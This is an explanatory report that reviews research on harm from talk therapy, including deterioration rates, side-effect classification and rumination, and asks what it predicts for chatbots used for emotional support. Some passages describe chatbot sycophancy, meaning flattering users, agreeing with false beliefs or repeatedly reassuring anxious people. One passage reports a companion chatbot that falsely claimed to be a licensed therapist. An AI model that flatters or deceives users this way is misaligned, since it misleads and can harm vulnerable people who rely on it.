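# What research on harm from psychotherapy predicts about conversational AI

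## What counts as harm from talk therapy

Psychotherapy, or talk therapy, treats mental distress through planned conversation with a trained person. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), one of the most heavily studied kinds, works on habits of thought and action. Psychodynamic therapy focuses on the patient's history and relationships, and client-centred therapy relies mainly on attentive, accepting listening. Decades of trials show that such treatments help people on average. They also leave a minority worse off, and a small branch of clinical research has tried to work out how. Because people now take to chatbots many of the problems they might once have taken to a therapist, this research is a sensible place to start looking for the harm chatbots might do. But "harm" covers several different things, and clinicians were slow to separate them.

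### Bergin's deterioration effect

In 1952 the psychologist Hans Eysenck claimed that patients in psychotherapy did no better than people who recovered without it. Early studies seemed to support him, because treated and untreated groups had similar average results. In 1966 the psychologist Allen Bergin re-examined seven of those studies and looked at the spread of results instead of the average. *Negative Effects From Psychological Treatments* (Barlow, 2010) recounts that most of the untreated people improved a little, while the treated patients ranged from marked improvement to marked deterioration. Their gains and losses cancelled out, so a researcher who looked only at averages would conclude that therapy did nothing. Bergin called the lower end of that spread the deterioration effect, and by 1971 he had counted 30 studies that showed it.

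The argument rests on the comparison with untreated people, because distressed people get worse for many reasons and one patient's decline during therapy is weak evidence of harm. Bergin argued that decline went further among treated people than among controls. His evidence was rough. He noted that the two groups often differed in severity at the start and that many "untreated" people had found help elsewhere. Nobody could go back and find out which patients had got worse, or why. *Clinicians' Perspectives on Negative Effects of Psychological Treatments* (Bystedt, Rozental and colleagues, 2014) reports May and Rachman's objection that he had not shown cause and effect. Still, the same widened spread of outcomes in seven unrelated studies is hard to attribute to chance.

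Barlow recalls that his first psychotherapy course, in 1965, began with client-centred therapy because the instructor thought students could do the least damage with it. But in Bergin's preliminary data from 1963, client-centred therapy was the one approach with some evidence of making clients worse. Even preliminary data like these are a reason not to treat a gentle manner as proof of safety.

### One patient, several classifications

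Bergin's effect describes groups of patients, but a clinician with a single patient needs a way to sort events. Many later researchers have borrowed a scheme that Michael Linden of the Charité hospital in Berlin published in 2013. The clinician first lists everything burdensome that happens during or after treatment, whatever its cause. Each item is an *unwanted event*. The clinician then judges whether the treatment caused it and, if so, whether the therapist delivered the treatment correctly. An event caused by correctly delivered treatment is an *adverse treatment reaction*, or side effect, and one caused by incorrectly delivered treatment is a *malpractice reaction*.

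Schermuly-Haupt, Linden and Rush (2018), in *Unwanted Events and Side Effects in Cognitive Behavior Therapy*, applied the scheme by interviewing 100 therapists about one current patient each. One patient, a 27-year-old woman with depression, social phobia, obsessive-compulsive disorder and personality disorders, had completed 42 sessions. In therapy she had discussed the disadvantages of staying in an exploitative relationship. She then broke up with her boyfriend and felt very sad for weeks, though she hoped the decision would benefit her.

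The break-up is at first listed only as an unwanted event. Her therapist attributed it to the discussions in therapy. The researchers saw no sign of gross errors and knew that supervisors had followed the treatment closely, so they recorded a side effect that was "very severe" and lasted weeks. If the boyfriend had left her for a job abroad, the same sadness would have been an unwanted event unrelated to treatment. If the therapist had ordered her to leave him, or had kept pressing after she said she was not ready, it would have been a malpractice reaction. Her grief might be identical in each case, so somebody has to reconstruct what led to the event in order to classify it.

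Someone also has to decide whether the event was unwanted. Schermuly-Haupt and colleagues concede that a patient might count a break-up among the benefits of therapy. Their judgement of cause was also uncertain. They used five ratings, from "definitely unrelated" to "definitely related", and counted an event as a side effect only if it got the top rating. Of the 100 patients, 43 had at least one side effect. With the next two ratings included, the figure would have been 63. Because 98 patients had some unwanted event, a bare count of bad things that happen to people in therapy, or to people who use chatbots, is weak evidence that either caused harm.

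Papers use these terms inconsistently. The diagram in the 2018 study places malpractice under adverse treatment reactions, while Klatte, Strauss and colleagues (2018), in *Adverse effects of psychotherapy*, use the term only for the effects of correctly applied treatment. This report uses the narrower sense below because it is clearer. Klatte and colleagues also add the practical rule that an event serious enough to need intensive treatment calls for a response, whatever caused it.

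### Why distress in a session is not enough

Therapists once thought strong emotion was dangerous in itself. Barlow's teachers in the 1960s told him never to provoke more than mild anxiety. Psychoanalysts worried about overwhelming a patient's defences. The behaviour therapist Joseph Wolpe thought intense fear might bring on a kind of complete shutdown, so his treatment for phobias took patients from their mildest fears to their strongest in very small steps. Around 1970, researchers began trying a bolder treatment for severe phobias, exposure therapy, in which the patient faces the feared thing directly and stays with it, guided by the therapist. Those experiments began to show that anxiety was part of how the treatment worked, so a therapist who shielded the patient from it was withholding the treatment.

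Bystedt and colleagues surveyed 74 Swedish clinicians, nearly all of them cognitive or behaviour therapists. Many described short-term discomfort as an unavoidable part of therapy, but warned that patients who are unprepared for it may quit early and be less inclined to seek help again. For *A Risk Taxonomy for Evaluating AI-Powered Psychotherapy Agents*, Steenstra and Bickmore (2025) interviewed ten psychology professionals and a malpractice lawyer, who distinguished "intentional discomfort" from unintended harm. The interviewees also found the two hard to tell apart during a session, partly because some harm appears only later, when the patient broods on what the therapist said.

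Schermuly-Haupt and colleagues count the distress of exposure therapy as a side effect even when it is necessary and intended, because a patient would be better off with an equally effective treatment that did not cause it. They compare this to cancer surgery. Removing a breast may once have been unavoidable, but nobody wanted it, and surgeons later developed operations that spared the breast.

The two positions are compatible if burden is distinguished from harm. Distress in a session is a burden and counts as an unwanted event. It amounts to harm when it leaves the patient worse off than she would have been without it, for instance because it outlasts any benefit or drives her out of treatment. Mays and Franks, two earlier researchers, counted a decline in functioning as a "negative outcome" only if it was significant and persisted well after therapy ended. Similarly, whether a user feels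 upset or soothed at the end of a chatbot conversation does not establish whether it harmed them.

### Deterioration as a number

If the question is whether a person has ended up worse, someone has to measure it, and measurements of mood are noisy. A person who fills in the same depression questionnaire on Monday and Wednesday will rarely get exactly the same score. The usual way to separate a real decline from noise is the reliable change index, for which Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, set out the standard form:

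RCI = (later score − earlier score) / S_diff

S_diff = SD × √(2(1 − r))

SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. The reliability, r, is the correlation between two sets of scores from the same people, taken close enough together that little should have changed. A perfectly reliable questionnaire has an r of 1, which makes S_diff zero. The typical error in a single score is SD × √(1 − r). The 2 under the root is there because a change involves two scores, each with its own error. S_diff is how much scores would typically differ between two occasions if nobody had really changed. If the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96, a change that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

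The PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, makes a convenient example. It has nine questions about the past two weeks, each scored from 0 to 3, so the total runs from 0 to 27 and higher is worse. Scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression. *Adverse Childhood Experiences and Psychological Correlates in College Students* gives its reliability over 48 hours as 0.84. Take an SD of 6 for illustration:

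S_diff = 6 × √(2 × 0.16) = 6 × 0.566 ≈ 3.4

1.96 × 3.4 ≈ 6.7

PHQ-9 scores are whole numbers, so only a rise of 7 points or more counts as deterioration. Suppose a man scores 11 when he starts therapy and 16 six weeks later. He has moved from the moderate band to the moderately severe one and may well feel worse. But his index is 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5, so the rise could be noise. If he had scored 18, his index would be about 2.1 and he would count as deteriorated.

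The threshold depends on the formula's inputs. With a standard deviation of 5, it is 6 points, which is also the threshold that NHS England's *NHS talking therapies manual* (2018) sets for the PHQ-9. Two services that use different thresholds can therefore report different rates of deterioration for the same patients.

The method also has limitations. About one in forty people who have not changed will meet the threshold for deterioration by chance, which matters little in a clinic of fifty but a good deal in a population of millions. Somebody who starts at 21 or above cannot rise 7 points on a scale that stops at 27, so the most depressed people can never meet this definition of deterioration. The index also doesn't show why someone got worse. *No pain, no gain revisited*, a study of patients' good and bad experiences of therapy, notes that some people are already getting worse when they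 begin treatment and that others run into trouble in the rest of their lives. To tell whether therapy caused harm, researchers need a control group of similar people who don't get the treatment, whose rate of worsening shows what would have happened anyway.

### What the questionnaires ask

A symptom score also leaves out most of what happened to the woman who left her boyfriend. Her depression score might even have improved. Researchers have therefore written questionnaires that measure negative effects directly. Three that come up repeatedly are Linden's own Unwanted Events–Adverse Treatment Reactions (UE-ATR) checklist, the Inventory for the Assessment of Negative Effects of Psychotherapy (INEP), and the Negative Effects Questionnaire (NEQ). Herzog, Lauff and colleagues (2019) compared them with several others in *Assessing the unwanted*. The table draws on their review.

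| Questionnaire | Who answers | What it covers | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UE-ATR checklist | Therapist | New or worse symptoms, distress, strains at home and at work, stigma, tension or excessive closeness with the therapist; severity of each event and its link to treatment | Misconduct by the therapist |
| INEP | Patient | 21 items on changes in oneself, relationships, family and friends, work, stigma and misconduct by the therapist | Quality of the therapy; failure to improve |
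| NEQ | Patient | 32 items on symptoms, quality of treatment, dependency, stigma, hopelessness and failure; how much each effect bothered the patient, and whether treatment caused it | Changes in family life and work |

The omissions come from a grid of 17 topics, which may contain errors. It marks the NEQ as not covering dependency, although the same review lists dependency as one of that questionnaire's subscales. The grid is still reliable enough to support the broader finding that no topic appears in every instrument the team compared, and no two instruments cover the same set of topics.

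The UE-ATR checklist depends on the therapist noticing unwanted events. Before Schermuly-Haupt and colleagues went through it with 100 therapists, 74 were not aware of any unwanted event or side effect in the patient they were describing, so the checklist may be most useful as a prompt. Patients complete the INEP and the NEQ themselves, and they know what hurt but may not know why. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The preliminary development and psychometric properties of the Psychotherapy Side Effects Scale*, criticize both questionnaires for combining side effects with malpractice, so a high score could reflect either a hard but sound treatment or a bad therapist. Herzog and colleagues found no test–retest figures for either questionnaire. Without them, nobody can calculate a reliable change index for the harm score or tell whether a rise of a few points is meaningful.

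The older Vanderbilt Negative Indicators Scale instead used raters, who listened to tape recordings of sessions and scored 42 signs of trouble, including unrealistic expectations, poor rapport and errors in technique. According to *Negative Effects of Psychological Treatments*, the paper that introduced the NEQ, the scale was first evaluated on samples of only 10 and 18 patients, and agreement between raters was uneven. This approach looks more practical for chatbots, because every session leaves a transcript. The checklist for therapists suits chatbots poorly because there is no therapist to interview. Questionnaires for patients suit them better, but they can miss harms that patients don't recognize, and this weakness gets worse with chatbots. A person who has come to share a false belief with a chatbot, or to prefer its company to other people's, may not regard that as an unwanted event.

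### From the clinic to the chatbot

Three kinds of chatbot matter here. *General-purpose chatbots*, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions on any subject, and nobody built or approved them as a treatment. *Companion chatbots*, such as Replika and the characters on Character.AI, play a friend, a partner or an invented person. Companies design *therapy chatbots*, using psychological principles, to improve well-being. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of May 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved none of these to diagnose, treat or cure a mental disorder. These categories can overlap. For example, Steenstra and Bickmore describe a Character.AI chatbot that claimed several years' experience as a licensed therapist.

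Mengesha and colleagues write that general-purpose AI systems have reached billions of users since late 2022, and that people use them as health tools by default because healthcare organisations have been cautious about AI. But data on deployment and use are missing or private for most kinds of AI harm. Outsiders rarely know how many people use a given system, let alone how many use it for emotional support, so they lack a good denominator for calculating a rate of harm.

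All three kinds can be prone to *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. Human therapists have this tendency to a lesser degree, or at least train against it. Developers first train a language model to predict text and then adjust it to human preferences. Usually, people compare answers to the same message, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer tunes the chatbot towards answers with high predicted scores. People tend to like agreement and praise, at least in the moment. To the extent that their ratings reflect this, the tuning favours agreement along with accuracy and helpfulness. Sycophancy can therefore develop without anyone intending it, and its strength varies with the model and the training. Therapists may want to be liked too, but in the Berlin study a supervisor reviewed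 their recordings after every fourth session. The American Psychological Association has warned US regulators about chatbots that reinforce a user's thinking when they ought to challenge it.

As a working rule, a mechanism of harm from therapy should carry over to conversational AI to the extent that its conditions are present in a text conversation with a machine. Linden gave an example in The Carlat Report's *Side effects of psychotherapy*. A patient comes to therapy about conflict with a spouse, the therapist steers the talk towards bad events in the past, and soon the patient feels that their whole life has been a mess. The conditions are a distressed person, a conversation partner who keeps inviting painful memories, and nobody to put them in proportion. All three can be present in a conversation with a chatbot, so this mechanism should carry over. The experts whom Steenstra and Bickmore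 interviewed named burnout and distraction as sources of harm from therapists, but these should not carry over because a program has neither.

In the eleven interviews, the experts mostly thought that an AI therapist carries the basic risks of human therapy, and that these may be greater, chiefly because the software cannot see a face or hear a voice. Their opinions are not evidence of outcomes. The same experts often rated AI above human therapists who work by text message, since both lack those cues. This fits the rule of ingredients, that what matters is the channel and what passes through it. The rule's predictions still have to be tested against evidence, and it will miss any risk unique to machines.

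The main objection to applying the language of side effects to chatbots is that it treats ordinary conversation as medicine, when most chatbot use is not treatment. Someone who complains to ChatGPT about a sister has no diagnosis, treatment plan or therapist, and has not consented to treatment. The reply is that the mechanisms of harm do not depend on whether a conversation is called therapy. If repeated reassurance keeps an anxious person anxious, it should do so whether it comes from a psychologist, a husband or a program, because the effect comes from asking for reassurance and receiving it.

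The reply holds for mechanisms but not for rates. People in therapy are mostly unwell, while chatbot users are a far more mixed group, so harm rates from clinics can't be applied directly to chatbots. The objection also exposes a gap in Linden's scheme. Telling a side effect from a malpractice reaction requires a standard of correct treatment, and a general-purpose chatbot has none. When it reassures the same person for the fortieth time in a week, it may be working exactly as its developer intended, and nobody can say whether the anxiety that follows is a side effect or a malpractice reaction. Researchers studying chatbots can start with unwanted events and deterioration, because identifying them doesn't require such a standard.

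## How often patients get worse, and compared with what

Published estimates of the share of people who end up worse off after therapy range from about 3% to well over 50%. Most of this variation arises because researchers asked different people different questions.

### What each study counted

Mike Crawford and colleagues carried out the largest survey, in England and Wales. They asked people who were in treatment for anxiety or depression, or who had recently left it, whether they had experienced "lasting bad effects from the treatment". Of 14,587 respondents, 763 (5.2%) agreed. To agree, a patient had to believe both that the effect had lasted and that the treatment had caused it. About four in five people who received the questionnaire did not return it, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

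McQuaid, Sanatinia and colleagues (2021), in *Patient experience of lasting negative effects of psychological interventions*, asked former patients of secondary care services in England, which treat more severe and complicated cases, whether they agreed with the same statement. Ninety people did, or 14.1% of those who answered. The team say they took the word "lasting" from earlier interviews, in which patients described feeling unsettled during therapy and then working through it. The rate is probably higher because these patients were sicker, though only 15% of those invited took part. A study that Chen and colleagues cite found a similar difference between settings, with 37.3% of inpatients and 15.2% of outpatients reporting at least one side effect on the INEP questionnaire.

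The figure above 50% comes from Germany, where Strauss, Gawlytta and colleagues (2021, *Negative effects of psychotherapy*) screened 5,562 adults and interviewed 244 who had been in therapy within the past six years. Interviewers asked about 20 negative effects from a short version of the NEQ. Of the 244, 83.2% had experienced at least one, and 56.6% thought therapy had caused at least one. The most common effect, reported by 57.8%, was the return of unpleasant memories, and about two-thirds of those who reported it blamed it on therapy. Remembering painful things is often part of therapy, so many of these people were describing a burden rather than a harm.

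A list of 20 effects also gives people 20 chances to say yes. If each effect independently occurred in only 4% of patients, about 56% would still report at least one (1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.56). Real effects aren't independent, and some were far more common than 4%, but a long checklist will turn low rates for individual effects into a high rate of reporting at least one. When interviewers asked the same people whether therapy had made particular parts of their lives worse, the rates were much lower. The highest was 13.1%, for both physical well-being and ability to work.

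Clinical trials mostly count how many patients got worse on a symptom questionnaire, regardless of what the patients blame. *In the Absence of Effects* (Rozental, Andersson and Carlbring, 2019) gives 5% to 10% as the usual rate for depression and anxiety. *Effects of Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in Routine Care for Adults* (Etzelmueller, Vis and colleagues, 2020) found an average of only 2.9% in routine online CBT services, all of which gave patients a human guide.

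Much depends on the threshold. Cuijpers, Karyotaki and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of psychological treatments of depression in children and adolescents*, estimated that 6% of young patients deteriorated in therapy. McAleavey (2022), in *One in five, not one in 17, youth patients deteriorate during psychotherapy*, reworked the same results and got 19%. The reliable change index ignores any rise that could be noise, so it misses people who truly got a little worse. McAleavey assumed that changes in score follow a bell curve. In units of S_diff, the typical error in a change score, the published rates imply an average improvement of 2.23 and a standard deviation of 2.70. Some of that spread is only measurement error, and he removed it:

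√(2.70² − 1²) ≈ 2.5

If improvement follows a bell curve with an average of 2.23 and a standard deviation of 2.5, 19% of people get worse. McAleavey regards any true worsening as a serious problem. That seems too strict, since his 19% includes people whose depression rose too little for anyone to notice. But the 6% figure undercounts the people who got worse.

Studies of Australia's Better Access scheme, which subsidises therapy, span nearly the whole range of estimates. Allison, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *Could negative outcomes of psychotherapies be contributing*, report that 3% of patients in one survey described a significant deterioration. In an analysis of two long-running population studies, 20% to 40% of patients had worse mental health after therapy. The survey figure may be too low, because only 7.4% of the people invited responded, and most who did were regular users of the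 scheme, who presumably liked it. The higher figure has a different weakness, because it compares patients only with their earlier selves. People with mild symptoms got worse most often, and Allison and colleagues suggest that treatment might undermine these people's own ways of coping. That is possible, but people who start with few symptoms also have more room to get worse, and those who start in an unusually good week will probably look worse later with or without therapy.

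### Treated and untreated people

Researchers need a control group to choose between those explanations, and the comparison sometimes reveals harm that nobody suspected. *No pain, no gain revisited* describes the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study of the 1940s, in which researchers randomly assigned boys at risk of delinquency either to counselling and other services or to a control group. The boys who got help were more likely to commit crimes, receive a psychiatric diagnosis or die young than the boys in the control group. Without that group, the researchers could easily have attributed these outcomes to the boys' difficult start.

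In most trials of therapy for depression, treated people have got worse less often than controls. Karyotaki, Kemmeren and colleagues (2018), in *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?*, obtained individual records for 3,805 people from 13 trials. The treated participants worked through 5 to 11 online modules with no professional help on the content. The controls went on a waiting list, had their usual care or got some other inactive comparison. After 6 to 16 weeks, 5.8% of the treated people and 9.1% of the controls had deteriorated, which gives an odds ratio of 0.62. When even a one-point rise in symptom score counted as deterioration, the rates were 26.2% and 35.3%, so the advantage doesn't depend on a strict threshold.

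More people dropped out of the treatment groups (28%) than out of the control groups (22%). If treated people left because they were getting worse, the treatment would look safer than it was. Karyotaki and colleagues filled in the missing scores by assuming that dropouts fared like similar people who stayed. That assumption could be wrong, but it would have to be badly wrong to erase the result. If the controls who left did as well as the controls who stayed, about one in six of the treated dropouts would have to have deteriorated, nearly three times the rate among treated people who stayed.

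*Does Internet-based guided-self-help for depression cause harm?* (Ebert, Donkin and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar analysis of online programmes in which a therapist or coach supports the user. The table shows both analyses alongside the one for young people, most of whom had CBT, often in groups.

| Analysis | Treatment | Trials | Deteriorated with treatment | Deteriorated without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
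| Karyotaki and colleagues | Self-guided online CBT, adults | 13 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| Ebert and colleagues | Online self-help with a human guide, adults | 18 | 3.4% | 7.6% |
| Cuijpers and colleagues | Various therapies, children and adolescents | 40 | 6% | 13% |

The closest figure for adults in face-to-face therapy comes from a 2018 paper by Cuijpers, Reijnders and colleagues. *Negative effects of psychotherapies for adult depression* pooled 18 studies and found that treated patients had a 61% lower risk of deterioration than controls. This figure doesn't cover face-to-face therapy alone, because six of the studies tested guided self-help, according to the National Elf Service, a website that summarises mental health research. Only 6% of the trials that compared therapy with a control group had reported deterioration rates. If researchers are more likely to publish reassuring rates, the true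 reduction in risk is smaller.

A larger and newer analysis, *Psychological intervention in individuals with subthreshold depression* (Harrer, Sprenger and colleagues, 2025), pooled records from 50 trials of 10,671 people whose depressive symptoms were too mild for a diagnosis of major depression. The treated people's risk of deterioration was between 54% and 67% of the controls' risk, depending on the length of follow-up. People with mild symptoms often get worse, but more often without treatment, so therapy probably didn't cause most of the decline among the Australian patients with mild symptoms.

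Single trials are usually too small to be conclusive. *Effectiveness of Unguided Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Subthreshold Social Anxiety Disorder* found that 6% of the young people who used the programme got worse, against 24% of those who didn't. *Unguided bibliotherapy and digital self-help interventions based on cognitive behavioural therapy*, a trial with socially anxious students, found that fewer treated than untreated students got worse at several time points, but the differences were within the margin of error.

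### What a good average can hide

These results suggest that replacing a therapist with text on a screen need not raise the average rate of deterioration. Ebert and colleagues list several reasons to expect an increase: people might misapply the techniques, the help might be too weak for severe cases, nobody might see the early signs of trouble, and users might put off looking for something better. Over a few months, the benefits seem to have outweighed any such harm, but trials lasting 6 to 16 weeks would detect little of the harm from delay.

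A good average is also compatible with a harmed minority. Some people get worse who would have been fine without treatment, and others stay well who would have got worse. In Karyotaki's trials:

5.8% = 9.1% − (deterioration prevented) + (deterioration caused)

The trials show that treatment prevented 3.3 percentage points more deterioration than it caused, but not how much it prevented or caused. It might have prevented 3.3 points and caused none, or prevented 6.3 and caused 3. In Metapsy's patient guide *Can psychotherapy have negative effects?*, Pim Cuijpers writes that patients who get worse in therapy would probably have got worse anyway. That may be true of most of them, but it doesn't follow from the trial averages.

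To find a harmed minority, researchers have to look at groups of patients separately. When Ebert and colleagues did this, patients with little education had a higher risk of deterioration, and treatment gave them no statistically clear protection against it. The reassuring average result might therefore not hold for this group, though this doesn't prove that treatment harmed anyone. Karyotaki and colleagues found no effect of education, but 90% of the participants whose schooling they knew had at least a high school degree. That leaves about 260 people without one, among whom one would expect roughly 19 cases of deterioration across the treatment and control groups combined, which is too few to rule out much.

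### Scripted programmes and open-ended chatbots

The trials of online CBT programmes are good evidence about the risks of having no therapist, but weak evidence about the risks of what a chatbot might say. Unlike these programmes, whose developers wrote every module in advance, a chatbot composes a new reply to each message, so it can agree with a user that her sister is plotting against her, or keep assuring her that she isn't ill.

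Flexibility could also make a chatbot safer. Most self-guided programmes don't adjust to the user's current state, as Karyotaki and colleagues point out, so someone who is getting worse receives the same next module as everyone else. A chatbot can at least respond to what that person writes.

Programmes also come to an end. More than a quarter of the treated participants dropped out of the trials, and for anyone who also stopped using the programme, any harm it was doing stopped too. A chatbot has no set end, and a person who feels worse may well use it more. Many studies also screened participants for suicidal thoughts or intent, which a general-purpose chatbot does not do before someone starts using it. Of the 30 patient groups that Etzelmueller and colleagues reviewed, 22 came from studies that listed such thoughts or intent as a reason for exclusion.

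I expect the average result to apply best to a therapy chatbot that delivers fixed exercises for a few weeks. These trials become less useful for prediction the more freely a chatbot talks and the longer people use it, so predictions based on them about companion chatbots are little better than guesses.

### Who gets worse

McQuaid and colleagues looked for features of treatment that were associated with bad experiences. The odds of a poor answer about lasting bad effects were about three times as high among patients who felt they had not had the right number of sessions, and about twice as high among those who had not discussed their progress with the therapist. The odds were also higher among patients who felt they had been referred at the wrong time. But the researchers counted "neutral" answers as poor ones, which nearly doubled the group from 90 to 177. They also collected all the data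 in a single questionnaire, and patients who resent their therapy may remember all of it as badly run.

Even so, the finding about progress is plausible, because patients rarely mention bad reactions unless asked. It is worrying for chatbots because an open-ended chat, unlike a course of therapy, has no natural points for asking whether it is working unless the developer or the user adds them.

A weak relationship with the therapist is another warning sign. In the German sample, patients who rated the relationship lower blamed therapy for more negative effects. The correlation was −0.38, so these ratings account for roughly 15% of the variation in the number of effects. Patients often blame the therapist's behaviour, the relationship or a treatment that didn't suit them, according to *Mostly harmless?*, an article on the adverse effects of psychotherapy. An agreeable chatbot might well get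 fewer complaints of this sort. That would be a real gain if bad relationships cause harm, but not if people merely complain less about helpers they like while the harm remains.

Rozental and colleagues cite evidence that older patients and those with a partner are less likely to deteriorate. In Crawford's survey, people over 65 reported fewer lasting bad effects, while people from ethnic and sexual minorities reported more, as did patients who felt they had been given too little information about the treatment beforehand. INPSY's *When psychotherapy hurts*, a summary of a 2026 review, advises therapists to change their approach or refer the client elsewhere if deterioration persists, especially with adolescents, minority clients and users of online programmes. The differences between groups are too small to predict which individuals will be harmed.

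Counts of deterioration also leave out people who don't improve. Rozental and colleagues classified 26.8% of 2,118 patients treated with online CBT this way, and the odds were higher for those with severe symptoms or an anxiety disorder. A person can spend months in a treatment that does nothing when something else might have helped. With a chatbot that is cheap, pleasant and always available, those months could pass without anyone deciding that it had failed.

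### Harms that need a therapist in the room

The NEQ doesn't cover misconduct, so Strauss and colleagues added six questions from the INEP. The table sorts the answers by what each harm requires and includes the return of unpleasant memories for comparison. The last column applies the working rule that a harm should carry over to conversational AI if what it requires is present in a text conversation.

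| Harm | Patients out of 244 | What it requires | Prediction for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual assault | 1 | Physical presence | Disappears |
| Physical assault | 1 | Physical presence | Disappears |
| Breach of confidentiality | 1 | A secret and someone who can disclose it | Changes, because a company may hold the record |
| Feeling forced to do something | 16 | Authority or persistence | Probably weaker |
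| Feeling mocked | 14 | Words | Possible, but probably rarer |
| Feeling violated by the therapist's statements | 41 | Words | Carries over |
| Return of unpleasant memories, blamed on therapy | About 97 | Words | Carries over |

Pressure is the hardest to predict. In exposure therapy, for example, a frightened patient may feel forced to continue when the therapist is standing in the lift with him, whereas he can leave a chatbot by closing the window. But a chatbot can repeat a suggestion every day for months, and some people will find it hard to contradict one that sounds confident. Mockery should be rarer with chatbots because developers tune them towards replies that people like.

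Words alone can cause the common harms. The harms that require a body are rare but the most serious, and a single assault may outweigh many bad memories. This sample is too small to show how much harm a chatbot avoids by having no body, because one case in 244 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 44.

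## Rumination and repeated talk about distress

Painful memories that therapy brings back are more likely to do harm when the person can't stop thinking about them. Psychologists call this *rumination*, which means repeatedly dwelling on distress and its causes without moving towards a solution. People also ruminate in conversation, and the listener's response can prolong or shorten the rumination.

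### How dwelling on distress prolongs it

In 1987 the psychologist Susan Nolen-Hoeksema proposed that the length of a low mood depends partly on how a person responds to it. *Making “Joy Pie” to Stay Joyful*, a study of self-care among college students, summarises three mechanisms from her theory by which brooding prolongs a low mood. If a man broods over a missed promotion, for example, his low mood brings other failures to mind, and he interprets his present situation in their light. This makes him pessimistic, so he thinks of fewer good solutions. He then puts off calling a former colleague about a job, and his circumstances get worse, which gives him more to brood about. *The effects of cognitive-behavioural therapy on mood-related ruminative response style*, a study of depressed adolescents, adds that people who talk a lot about their ruminations tire their listeners, who then give them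 less support.

*Psychometric properties of the 10-item ruminative response scale in Chinese university students* recounts an early test of whether rumination predicts depression. Nolen-Hoeksema and Jannay Morrow had questioned a group of Stanford students two weeks before the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989, and those who already tended to ruminate were more depressed afterwards. In a later experiment, the two researchers asked students to spend eight minutes thinking about either their feelings or neutral scenes. Among students who were already low, thinking about their feelings worsened their mood, while thinking about neutral scenes improved it. Neither task had much effect on the other students. Asking people to explore their feelings can therefore be harmless to most of them and bad for a minority.

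Thinking hard about a problem can also help. Edward Watkins, a psychologist at the University of Exeter, distinguishes abstract from concrete thinking. "Why does this always happen to me?" is abstract, because it is about a person's whole life and has no answer that would settle it. A concrete question, such as "How did the argument start, and what could I say tomorrow?", is about a single event and can be answered. In 2005 Watkins and Michelle Moulds reported that depressed patients solved social problems better after thinking about themselves concretely than after doing so abstractly. *Efficacy of cognitive behavioral therapy in treating repetitive negative thinking*, a 2025 meta-analysis, cites evidence that how people think predicts mental disorder better than what they think about. A filter that looks for sad topics would therefore detect rumination poorly.

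People who ruminate may also be poor at noticing when it harms them. According to *The lifeworld of people who ruminate*, they believe at the time that they are gaining insight into their problems.

### Friends who ruminate together

In 2002 the psychologist Amanda Rose named the shared form of rumination *co-rumination*. Two friends repeatedly discuss the same problem, speculate about its causes and dwell on how bad it feels. Among the American schoolchildren she studied, those who co-ruminated more had closer friendships and also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. *Co-rumination and depression* (Badawi and Ingram, 2025) describes the pattern as well documented in depression.

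In a study published in 2007, Rose and two colleagues followed 813 pupils for six months. Girls who co-ruminated more at the start became closer to their friends but also more depressed and anxious. Boys who co-ruminated more became closer to their friends without the rise in symptoms. Pupils with more symptoms and pupils with better friendships also went on to co-ruminate more, so the influence seemed to run both ways. The researchers did not assign pupils to co-ruminate, so a third factor could explain part of the link. But if co-rumination and symptoms do increase each other, this is hard for the friends to notice because their friendship is improving at the same time.

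### Exercises that backfire

Well-designed exercises can also leave people who ruminate worse off. In a trial reported in 2010, the psychologist Gerald Haeffel randomly assigned one of three self-help workbooks to first-year college students whose habits of thought put them at risk of depression. The first taught the standard CBT skill of identifying and disputing negative thoughts, the second taught cognitive skills in a less traditional way, and the third taught study skills. Among students who ruminated a lot and were under stress, those given the standard CBT workbook had more depressive symptoms afterward than those given either of the others, and the difference remained four months later.

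Haeffel suggested that people who ruminate may identify a negative thought, as the workbook tells them to, but then get stuck on it because they struggle to dispute it without a trained professional. The trial was small and the harm appeared only in a subgroup, so the finding needs to be repeated in a larger trial. It is consistent with the eight-minute experiment, in which paying attention to feelings hurt only the students who were already low.

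### Lessons for every pupil

Schools have tried something similar on a far larger scale, teaching emotional skills to whole classes whether or not the pupils had any problem. *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of universal school-based mindfulness training* (Kuyken, Ball and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest of these trials, MYRIAD, which involved 85 British schools and 8,376 pupils, mostly aged 11 to 14. Half the schools taught ten lessons in mindfulness, either as extra lessons or in place of others. Mindfulness teaches people to notice their thoughts and feelings with curiosity and kindness. The other schools continued their usual social and emotional teaching. A year later, the groups differed in depression risk by 0.005 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06). On a 60-point questionnaire with a standard deviation of 10, that would be a twentieth of a point.

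Even this precise result does not rule out some harm. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and 10% of pupils are above a threshold for depression. A rise of 0.06 standard deviations, the top of the interval, would increase that share to about 11.1%, or 11 more pupils in every thousand. Montero-Marin, Allwood and colleagues (2022), in *School-based mindfulness training in early adolescence*, found that pupils already at risk of mental health problems did slightly worse with the lessons than similar pupils without them, but the difference was too small to matter clinically. Jones, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Longer term impact of universal school-based mindfulness training*, report that the small negative effects had disappeared by the second year. The pandemic had interrupted the study by then, and the team reached only about 42% of the larger of its two cohorts.

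WISE Teens, an Australian programme, had a worse result. In a 2023 study by Lauren Harvey and colleagues, roughly half of about a thousand pupils took eight weekly lessons based on dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches people to tolerate and manage strong emotions. Straight after the course, those pupils reported more depression and anxiety, and worse relationships with their parents, than pupils in ordinary classes. The differences were small and most had faded six months later, but relationships with parents were still worse.

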